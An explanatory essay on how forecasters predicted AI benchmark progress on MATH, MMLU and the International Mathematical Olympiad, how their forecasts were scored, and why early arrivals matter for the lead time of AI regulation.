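# Why AI capabilities have arrived earlier than experts forecast, and what that means for planning regulation

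## How AI capabilities are forecast and how the forecasts are scored

AI capability forecasting means putting numbers and dates on what AI systems will be able to do. A forecaster might estimate the best system's score on a standard test next June, or the year in which a system will first match a specialist at a certain job. Once the date passes, anyone can compare the estimate with what happened. Since 2021, professional forecasters, AI researchers and subject experts have made many such estimates. On most of the tests, though not all, the models improved faster than the forecasters expected.

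### Foundation models and benchmarks

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many different tasks. Its examples included GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3 could do a passable job on many tasks that nobody had trained it for. Such abilities are hard to forecast because many of them emerge from training without the plan and schedule that engineers usually have when they build a feature on purpose, and developers discover them only afterwards.

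Forecasters mostly ask about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The state of the art is the best score that any system has reached by a given date. Benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the top scores get so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one model from another. On GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, the top models passed the human level within a year, and they did so about as quickly on its harder successor, SuperGLUE.

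Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had those two examples in mind when they built a much broader test, now known as MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. One easy question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). One hard question is which damaged blood vessel explains a patient's low blood calcium after thyroid surgery.

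"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" reports that crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. It estimates that experts would score 89.8%, which forecasters usually round to 90%. The estimate is less precise than the decimal place suggests, because it combines the scores of 95th-percentile test-takers, where those were available for the underlying exams, with educated guesses where they were not. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, but its three smaller versions all scored about 25%, so a forecaster who had seen only those three scores would have had no upward trend to extrapolate.

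*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, the other benchmark that matters for the early forecasts. It consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. The model must produce each answer itself rather than choose from options, and a program checks whether the answer matches the correct one. A typical easier problem asks how many different pairs of marbles a boy could pick if he has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is 7, one all-yellow pair and six pairs of mixed colours.

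MATH is hard for people too. Six university students each attempted 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The best model got 6.9%. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if scores kept rising with size at the observed rate. GPT-3 had roughly 10^11. The paper concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. Its estimate was a kind of conditional forecast, covering only the gains from making models larger.

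A forecasting question also needs a resolution rule, which sets out how the question will be settled once the outcome is known. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both benchmarks, commissioned a series of forecasts on them. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) explains that the outcome was the highest credible accuracy anyone had claimed by 30 June of the year in question for any system not trained on the test questions. Such details can change a result substantially. The MATH score that counted in June 2023 was 69.6%. Shortly afterwards, a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code, and readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether that should count, given that the human contestants get no calculator.

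### Forecast distributions and calibration

A forecaster who predicts "60% on MMLU by next June" has not said how sure she is. A forecast distribution is better because it gives probabilities to a range of outcomes. People usually describe a distribution by its percentiles. Suppose her 5th percentile is 48%, her median (the 50th percentile) is 60%, and her 95th percentile is 75%. She then thinks the score has a 5% chance of falling below 48% and is equally likely to land above or below 60%. Her 90% interval runs from 48% to 75%. A score of 80% would be a surprise, because she gave less than a 5% chance to a score that high.

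Percentiles are also useful for describing how a forecast turned out. In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result landed at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so his median forecast was a little too high for MATH and a little too low for MMLU, but both results were well within the range he considered likely.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result about nine times in ten, and about half the results fall above her medians. Good forecasts need more than calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe a weather forecaster who issues the long-run average distribution every day. That forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding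 whether to take an umbrella. They recommend making distributions as sharp, or concentrated, as possible while staying calibrated.

Calibration is also harder to judge for AI forecasts because the questions are few and related. One unexpectedly strong model can raise the scores on MATH and MMLU in the same month. If both results fall beyond the 95th percentile, they are some evidence of bad calibration, but weaker evidence than two independent misses would be.

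### Paying for honest probabilities

Paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened encourages them to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and says so, her expected payment is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the maximum. If she says 100% instead, her expected payment rises to 0.8 of the maximum.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines S(P, Q) as the score a forecaster can expect if she announces P while believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if only P = Q reaches the maximum. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. For yes-or-no questions, the forecasting site Metaculus rescales this to 100 × (1 + log₂ p),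 where p is that probability, so a 50% forecast earns 0 and complete certainty in the right answer earns 100. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who thinks an event is 80% likely. If she announces 80%, she gains 68 points when the event happens and loses 132 when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = 28. If she announces 90%, she gains 85 or loses 232, and her expected score drops to 21. At 99%, she gains 99 or loses 564, and her expected score is −34. Too much caution also lowers her expected score, though by less, to 24 if she announces 70%.

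The forecaster who said 99% gets the best score whenever the event happens, so a single correct call is poor evidence of skill. For a numerical question, such as a benchmark score, the same rule uses the probability density the forecaster assigned to the true value, so a narrow distribution in the wrong place scores very badly.

### Score error and date error

There are two ways to measure how far a forecast missed. Score error is the gap between the predicted and the actual score on a given date. Date error is the gap between the predicted and the actual date on which a capability arrives. They can give opposite verdicts on the same forecasters, because progress on a benchmark is rarely a straight line. Here is an invented benchmark with a common sort of curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat near the ceiling, together with two forecasts of it:

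| End of year | Actual score | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 12% | 45% |
| 4 | 75% | 45% | 75% |
| 5 | 86% | 75% | 82% |
| 6 | 89% | 86% | 84% |
| 7 | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| 8 | 91% | 90% | 86% |

Forecast A has the right curve one year late. It misses the year 3 score by 33 points, but its date error is never more than a year. Forecast B never misses a score by more than 5 points, but it predicts that a model will reach 86% in year 8, three years after this happens. The date error is roughly the score error divided by the slope of the curve in points per year, so a small score error on a flat stretch can mean a larger date error than a big score error on a steep one. Scores on MATH have had a steeper stretch than any in the table. According to Steinhardt, a single result in mid-2022, from a model named Minerva, raised the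 state of the art from about 7% to 50%.

Regulators need forecasts of when a capability will arrive because the regulatory lead time, from the start of work on a rule to the day it becomes binding, is years long, as the EU's AI Act showed. For a rule to be in force when the capability arrives, work on it has to start before the capability exists. Suppose the rule takes four years and the forecast puts the capability six years away. The regulator can wait two years before starting. If the capability arrives in year 3, the rule is three years late even though the drafting went to plan. If the capability arrives later than forecast, the regulator has the opposite problem of rules for a technology that does not yet exist. The alternative to relying on forecasts is to wait for visible harm. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models, notes that Congress had favoured drug-safety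 legislation for some time but passed the 1938 act requiring evidence of safety before sale only after an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937. The proposal also argues that work on testing methods, deployment conditions and the tracking of computing power has to begin early if licensing is to be workable later.

### Who makes the forecasts

Four kinds of people supply most of the forecast dates for AI capabilities, and they differ in how they were selected and what they stand to gain.

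Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) traces the label to ACE, a US government series of forecasting competitions, in which one research team, the Good Judgment Project, set out to identify its most skilled participants. The project ranked people by performance at the end of each season, which lasted about nine months and included over 100 questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). In the polls, it measured performance by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Identifying superforecasters takes thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions over several years, according to *Crowd Prediction Systems*,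 a comparison of elite and ordinary crowds. The ACE questions looked ahead a few weeks to several months, whereas questions about AI often look ahead several years in a single technical field, so a good record on ACE questions does not clearly show skill at forecasting AI.

Organisers typically find domain experts through publications or employers and invite them for their knowledge. Nobody has checked most of these experts' forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has compared experts with superforecasters more than once. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants and, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its current project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys over 300 experts (computer scientists, economists and technologists), 60 superforecasters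 and 1,400 members of the public every month. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years towards the project. Experts' formal forecasts differ from their casual remarks. Steinhardt had thought experts were worse than forecasters, based on hallway conversations, but revised that view after seeing how experts answered written questions with a little money at stake.

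Anyone can join an open forecasting crowd. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, and it is more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. Some platforms pay regular participants. In 2021, the CSET-Foretell platform offered 50 selected forecasters $200 a month each (Sempere 2021, *Forecasting Newsletter*) and accepted applications from people with a good record on sites like Metaculus. Hypermind, which ran the 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU, pays prize money.

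A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe if everyone's pay follows their score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that this fails when forecasters compete for a single prize. To come first among hundreds, a forecaster does better with a bold forecast that will probably be wrong than with a sensible one that resembles everyone else's. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found the same incentive in Metaculus tournaments that paid only the top few places, and found that these tournaments also gave forecasters a reason to withhold useful information. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided prize pools among forecasters with positive total scores, in proportion to the square of those scores. It considers this close to proper when a tournament has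 enough independent questions.

Company leaders volunteer their forecasts in interviews and essays, often without a probability and in words too vague to resolve. No scoring rule rewards them for accuracy, and the companies that pay them raise money on the expectation of fast progress. In the early results of the expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute found industry leaders far more optimistic about AI than either the experts or the public. But it would be a mistake to discount them entirely, because they have information that outsiders lack. One entrant in both the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament commented under Steinhardt's post that they had withdrawn from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

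## The 2021 forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group at Berkeley paid Hypermind's professional forecasters to answer six questions about AI. *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on Steinhardt's blog Bounded Regret, introduced the questions. Two were geopolitical, about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use. The other four each asked for the state of the art on one benchmark on 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

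Besides MATH and MMLU, the group chose Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short video clips, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-10, a system sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and lorries. In the adversarial version, an attacker slightly alters the pixels of each photograph in the way most likely to fool the system, and the score is the share of photographs it still classifies correctly.

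Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four target dates with more money for the later ones. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and entries stayed open until the end of September 2021. Scores from models that were not available to the public also counted. Under the contest's MMLU rules, quoted in Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a score in a company's blog post was enough.

### The first results

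| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | about 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, the forecasters expected a gain of about 6 percentage points, but the models gained 43.

The MMLU forecast of 57.1% looks even more cautious if it started from a higher base than 44%, which was GPT-3's score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The MMLU leaderboard, reproduced in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), also lists a score of 53.9% for a version of GPT-3 with extra training. A forecaster who started from that score was expecting a gain of only about 3 points. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0% in December 2021, already above the forecast. In March 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla scored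 67.5% with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, because DeepMind had trained it on much more text.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google released on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had waited a day, the score that counted would have been about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%, and the first round would have suggested that forecasters expected too much of AI at mathematics.

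The forecasters' median predictions for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. On that path, a model would reach Minerva's score of 50.3% shortly before June 2025, so Minerva was almost three years early. Releasing it a day later would have made no real difference to that gap.

Forecasters were much more accurate on the other two benchmarks. They predicted 73.0% on the video test, and the result was 75.3%. On adversarial CIFAR-10 they predicted 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%, the only one of the four results below the forecast.

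Steinhardt found the CIFAR-10 result somewhat worrying because resistance to attack is a safety property, whereas the other three benchmarks measure capability. If forecasters underestimate what models can do and also overestimate how well they resist attempts to fool them, a regulator who relies on the forecasts will make both mistakes. But one benchmark is weak evidence of that pattern, especially since the shortfall was less than 4 points and the result was within the range forecasters considered possible. The result is better evidence that forecasters weren't giving low numbers to everything, so a general habit of caution can't explain their low forecasts on MATH.

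### How Minerva reached 50%

Minerva began as PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters. Google trained it further on technical writing, mostly scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation. Developers had often filtered formulas out of the web text they collected for language models, but Google kept them in. The extra text came to 38.5 billion tokens (fragments of words), about 5% as much as PaLM had already seen. Google stopped the training after 26 billion tokens, before the model had gone through all of the extra text once.

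Google also had the model write out its working before giving a final answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few worked examples, which the model imitates. A language model generates text one piece at a time, so if it has to answer immediately, it has nowhere to do the intermediate arithmetic. Working in steps had already added about 40 points to PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. On other tasks the gain ranged from about 5 to 25 points.

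The last factor was majority voting, which added almost 17 points. Minerva attempted each problem many times, and Google counted the most common final answer as its response. To see why this works, suppose a model solves a certain problem on 30% of its attempts and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably be wrong, but over a couple of hundred attempts the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes. Voting doesn't help when the model keeps making the same mistake.

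The full model scored only 7 points higher than a version with 62 billion parameters, which is almost nine times smaller. Even without voting, the full model would have scored about 33%, higher than the forecasters' median forecast for 2024.

Minerva passed 40% with about 5 × 10^11 parameters, far fewer than the 10^35 estimated in the MATH paper. Google had changed the training text and the way the model answered as well as its size, so the result does not refute that estimate. But anyone who used 10^35 to judge how far away 40% was would have been badly misled, because the new methods arrived within sixteen months and none of them was complicated.

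### Were the forecasters just bad at it?

Several features of the contest may partly excuse the poor forecasts in the first round. The average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per target date, which doesn't pay for much research. Hypermind's interface capped the standard deviation of a forecast, so contestants could not always express their full uncertainty. They also may not have had the right skills, since most professional forecasting is about geopolitics.

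Eli Lifland's entries are useful for testing these excuses because he published them and later reviewed his mistakes. He was a strong forecaster, ranked first overall on CSET-Foretell. In his notes on the MMLU question, he complained, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the interface had let him widen it. On MATH, he had not reached the cap on standard deviation. He would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several distributions, as Metaculus allows, but he was about 90% sure that the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap may therefore explain his miss on MMLU, but it can't explain his miss on MATH.

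Lifland came 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above average, even though he missed badly on both questions. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he attributes his errors to underestimating how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and to giving too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, had pointed out one such rise in a comment on Steinhardt's results. The best score on the LAMBADA benchmark went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the original paper. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards.

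The small prizes are a weaker explanation for the low forecasts than they seem, because Steinhardt also commissioned a well-paid forecast. He paid Samotsvety, a group he chose for its track record and interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. Its members earned a high hourly rate and used software that allowed any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance to a 2026 score above 50.3%, the score Minerva reached four years earlier. Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so his own forecast and the group's may not be independent, but it is still hard to attribute the group's forecast to low pay or restrictive software.

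Steinhardt had expected even less progress. The median forecast of 52% for 2025 surprised him when he saw it in August 2021, and he wasn't sure that the top of his own range would have included 50%. He assumed that the forecasters were right. When his group released MATH, at least one person had told them that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Steinhardt concluded from this that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the contestants. He may have been right, but his evidence was weak. No researchers had registered forecasts for him to check, so he relied on his impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. His students agreed that he did and disagreed only about how much faster.

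Another defense of the forecasters is that MATH was easier than its reputation. One person who had bet against fast progress in AI had relied on what other people said about the dataset. After Minerva's result, they downloaded the problems, decided they were relatively easy, and moved their median date for human-level AI only a few years earlier. It is reasonable to conclude less from the result for this reason, but this is a weaker defense of the forecasts themselves, because the problems were public in 2021 and the contestants could have read them too.

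### The second round

Steinhardt responded by registering his own forecasts. In July 2022, he and his group spent an hour predicting the scores for June 2023, and he published the reasoning along with the numbers.

For MATH, they started from the trend in the best score, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. Another year at that pace would have taken it to 85%, but they expected progress to slow to about 60% of that pace, which gave 71%. They also listed possible improvements to Minerva and estimated the gain from each. The most promising was a better way of choosing among Minerva's attempts at a problem. On at least 68% of problems, at least one of 256 attempts by the smaller Minerva was correct, with sound reasoning, but majority voting picked the right answer about 25 points less often. Their median estimate for all the improvements together was 21 points, which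 again gave 71%.

Forecasters also had to allow for a year in which nobody improved on Minerva. The leading labs had been publishing about 1.7 major language models a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^−1.7, or 18%. Steinhardt also considered work aimed specifically at mathematics, and put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at 12%. He then raised his median forecast slightly towards the Metaculus crowd's 74%, settling on 73%.

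Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Minerva was far better on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those subjects and Chinchilla scored 54.9%. A model with the strengths of both would score 67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was lower, at 72.5%, even with a year of further progress. Steinhardt wrote at the time that this seemed too low, and gave a median of 82%.

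GPT-4 then scored 86.4% on MMLU, about 4 points above Steinhardt's median, and the MATH result was about 3 points below his median. Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August 2022, a month after Steinhardt published his forecasts and reasons, but the MMLU result was still far outside their distribution. They did well on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and contained the result. One entrant suspected that the MMLU miss was partly due to the platform's display, which showed the current best score next to the question and may have pulled less informed forecasters down towards it.

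*AI Forecasting Two Years In* ranks Metaculus first, slightly ahead of Steinhardt. The AI experts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament come next, followed by the tournament's superforecasters, with Hypermind last.

Steinhardt drew up this ranking himself and was also responsible for settling any disputed result on MATH, an arrangement he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy". This isn't a serious problem, because he had published his distributions in advance and anyone can compare them with the results. The ranking's reliance on just two questions is a bigger problem. The tournament had also not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt judged its participants largely by comparing their forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. The top and bottom places are therefore more secure than the two in the middle.

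Even the Metaculus crowd was somewhat off on MATH, though this time the forecast was too high rather than too low. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the community median for June 2023 was 76.3% and the lower quartile was 70.7%, and the result was below both.

### Where the 2023 gains came from

The score of 69.6% came from Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who had given GPT-4 some further training for mathematics. Steinhardt tried to work out where the improvement over Minerva came from:

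| Source of the change | Points |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training text | +4 |
| Larger model | +5 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Further training on the model's own correct solutions | +8 |
| Less training text specific to mathematics | −1 |

The rows add up to 18 points, but the actual gain was 19.3. Each row is a guess because OpenAI had released few details about how it trained GPT-4.

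The largest gain on the list seems to have been accidental. The OpenAI researchers wanted the model to write each step of a solution on its own line, so that a program could separate the steps. They had the model solve practice problems, then trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. They intended this training only to teach the layout, but Steinhardt suspected that it had also raised the model's score, because he knew of earlier work in which a similar procedure had raised a model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%.

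Steinhardt had foreseen most of these sources of improvement, but he forgot that developers usually train larger models on more data. He also forgot that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, got 1.5 billion tokens of extra mathematical training, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

The improvement he had thought most promising, a better way of choosing among attempts, appeared in the same OpenAI paper and added about 10 points. It didn't count towards the forecast because the researchers had trained it on data that the contest's rules excluded. If it had counted, the result would have been close to 80%, and the forecasts from Steinhardt and Metaculus would both have been too low instead of too high. Their errors were small, but the 2021 forecast of 21% for the same date was far too low with or without the improvement.

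### When the two benchmarks ran out

The original MATH forecasts looked even worse by the last target dates. In December 2021, Barnett asked Metaculus forecasters what the best score would be by the start of 2025 (*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, 2021). The best score turned out to be 94.8%. OpenAI had announced a score of about 95% in September 2024 for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

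The contest's forecasters predicted a best score of 52% for June 2025, but the record had reached at least 94.8% by then. Their range was about 40% to 60%, although the cap on the interface may have made it too narrow. In 2021 Steinhardt extended their trend and noticed that it implied about 80% by 2028, which he found hard to believe. Models passed 80% in 2024, four years earlier.

The main steps on the two benchmarks were:

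| Date | System | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | GPT-3 | MMLU | 43.9% |
| March 2021 | Best model in the MATH paper | MATH | 6.9% |
| December 2021 | Gopher | MMLU | 60.0% |
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | MMLU | 67.5% |
| June 2022 | Minerva | MATH | 50.3% |
| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | MMLU | 75.2% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | MMLU | 86.4% |
| May 2023 | GPT-4 with further training | MATH | 69.6% |
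| September 2024 | o1 | MATH | 94.8% |

MMLU was close to saturation by the spring of 2023. The best score had risen by more than 42 points in under three years, and GPT-4 was within 4 points of the estimated expert level of 89.8%. By August 2023 the median Metaculus forecast for June 2024 was 90.2%, so forecasters already expected the best model to match the experts. MATH came close to saturation about a year and a half later, in late 2024. By then the best model scored higher than the Olympiad gold medallist in the MATH paper, and the remaining range of scores was too narrow to show much difference between strong models.

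The Metaculus crowd also underestimated how quickly MATH scores would rise. In July 2022, after seeing Minerva's result, its forecasters predicted a score of 83% in June 2024 and 88% in June 2025. These predictions were far more accurate than the 2021 forecast, but o1 still passed 88% nine months early.

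## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, the month Google released Minerva, Philip Tetlock's research team began a much larger forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Tetlock is a psychologist who had helped lead the Good Judgment Project. The tournament asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October, so they had four months to consider Minerva's 50.3% score on MATH. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed.

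### How the tournament worked

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the results, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reverses the two numbers, apparently by mistake. "Expert" covered a wide range of people. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited anyone who had studied existential risk "formally or informally". On two questions about AI spending and efficiency, about a third of the experts who answered specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

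The notice offered each participant between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over three or four months. Hypermind's contestants had earned about $80 per benchmark on average, so low pay is a weak explanation for the tournament's mistakes, although its participants had to answer far more questions for their money and in their hours. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, refining their forecasts over four stages and writing down the main arguments on each side. The organisers gave prizes for good written explanations.

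Some of the questions looked ahead as far as 2100, too far to wait before paying forecasters for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly. They recommended reciprocal scoring, in which a participant predicts what other forecasters will answer and is scored on how close she gets. If she expects the others to look for the right answer, her best strategy is to look for it too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with checkable answers. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those working under a proper scoring rule.

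Reciprocal scoring works badly when most of the group is wrong in the same direction. Suppose a participant thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening by 2100 but expects the others to say 1%. She gets the best score by answering 1%, even if 10% is the better estimate. The tournament used this method for its long-run questions, so the problem should not have affected the forecasts for 2024 and 2025.

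### The results on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four questions about AI. The expert figures are for domain experts, who answered questions in their own field.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
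| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

QuALITY is a reading test with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

The 9.3% for MATH is a probability from the superforecasters' combined forecast, not the share of them who expected the result. Because the chance of hitting one exact score is close to zero, the figure is probably the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the real one. That would put the result at about their 91st percentile.

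On this reading, all three benchmark results were inside both groups' 90% intervals, whereas the 2022 results for MATH and MMLU had been above the intervals of Hypermind's forecasters. The experts gave a 43.5% chance to a QuALITY result at least as high as the actual one, close to the 50% for a result at their median. A calibrated forecaster should also see many outcomes to which she gave a 25% chance. The superforecasters' 7.2% for MMLU is harder to attribute to chance, because a calibrated forecaster sees a result that far into the upper tail only about once in fourteen questions. Steinhardt's 2023 ranking, made before these four questions had resolved, also put the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters.

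These percentages may be based on only a few people's forecasts. Hadshar reports that only nine AI experts gave a date for the arrival of "advanced AI", compared with 32 to 34 superforecasters. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two unusually optimistic experts could have moved the expert group's figure by several points.

### The Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Contestants get six problems over two days and have to write full proofs for human graders. This makes it much harder than MATH, which requires only a final answer, though it is far from research mathematics.

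The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025, less than three years after the tournament closed. The experts' median had implied a wait of about eight years, and the superforecasters' about thirteen.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold standard that month, but Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that only Google officially entered, and the Olympiad certified its result. OpenAI tested its model on the same problems outside the competition and announced its score before Google did. OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). Google's certified result is enough to show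 that AI reached the gold standard, even if OpenAI's is excluded because it never entered.

DeepMind's systems reached silver level in 2024, which gave anyone still following the question a year's warning. That is little use to a regulator if a rule takes four years to write and bring into force. On that schedule, a regulator who trusted the experts' median would have started work in 2026, after the capability had arrived, and one who trusted the superforecasters would have started in 2031. Winning Olympiad medals doesn't need regulation, but the same error on a dangerous capability would have left several years without a rule.

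The gold medal is also the only one of the four outcomes that fell outside a group's 90% interval. Superforecasters gave it less than a 5% chance of happening as early as it did. The experts gave it 8.6%, which is too high for the result to refute their forecast.

### Climate technology went the other way

The tournament's climate questions are evidence against regulators simply moving every forecast date earlier, which would be an easy remedy if forecasters always underestimated new technology.

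| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups' forecasts were too high, and the experts were further off on both questions. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times the actual figure and the experts' was 60 times.

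This suggests that the experts' better results on AI may reflect a general tendency among people who work on a technology to expect it to advance quickly. That expectation happened to be closer to the truth in AI than in climate technology. The climate and AI experts were presumably mostly different people, and two climate questions are too few to establish such a tendency. But the comparison makes it harder to credit the AI experts with special insight just because their forecasts were higher.

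Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Most of the questions were not about AI benchmarks, so there could still be a real difference in accuracy between the groups on AI.

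### Forecasters against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. Even these median forecasts did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that they beat the assumption of no change.

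Many of the questions favoured the algorithms, which makes this result less damning. Some were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Suppose there are questions about twenty rare disasters, none of which occurs. An algorithm that predicts no change gives each disaster a 0% chance and gets a perfect score. A sensible forecaster who gives each one a 3% chance scores slightly worse on every question, even though she would be a better guide to the risk of another disaster.

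For AI benchmarks, continuing the trend would have worked better than assuming no change, which would have left the best MATH score at 50.3% forever. But it is not obvious which trend to use. Steinhardt had measured a rise of about 2.9 points a month up to June 2022. A straight line at that pace reaches 94.8% in October 2023, about eleven months before a model reached that score in September 2024. That forecast would have been too early, whereas the participants' forecasts were too late. For the Olympiad, a forecaster in 2022 had no series of past AI results to extend.

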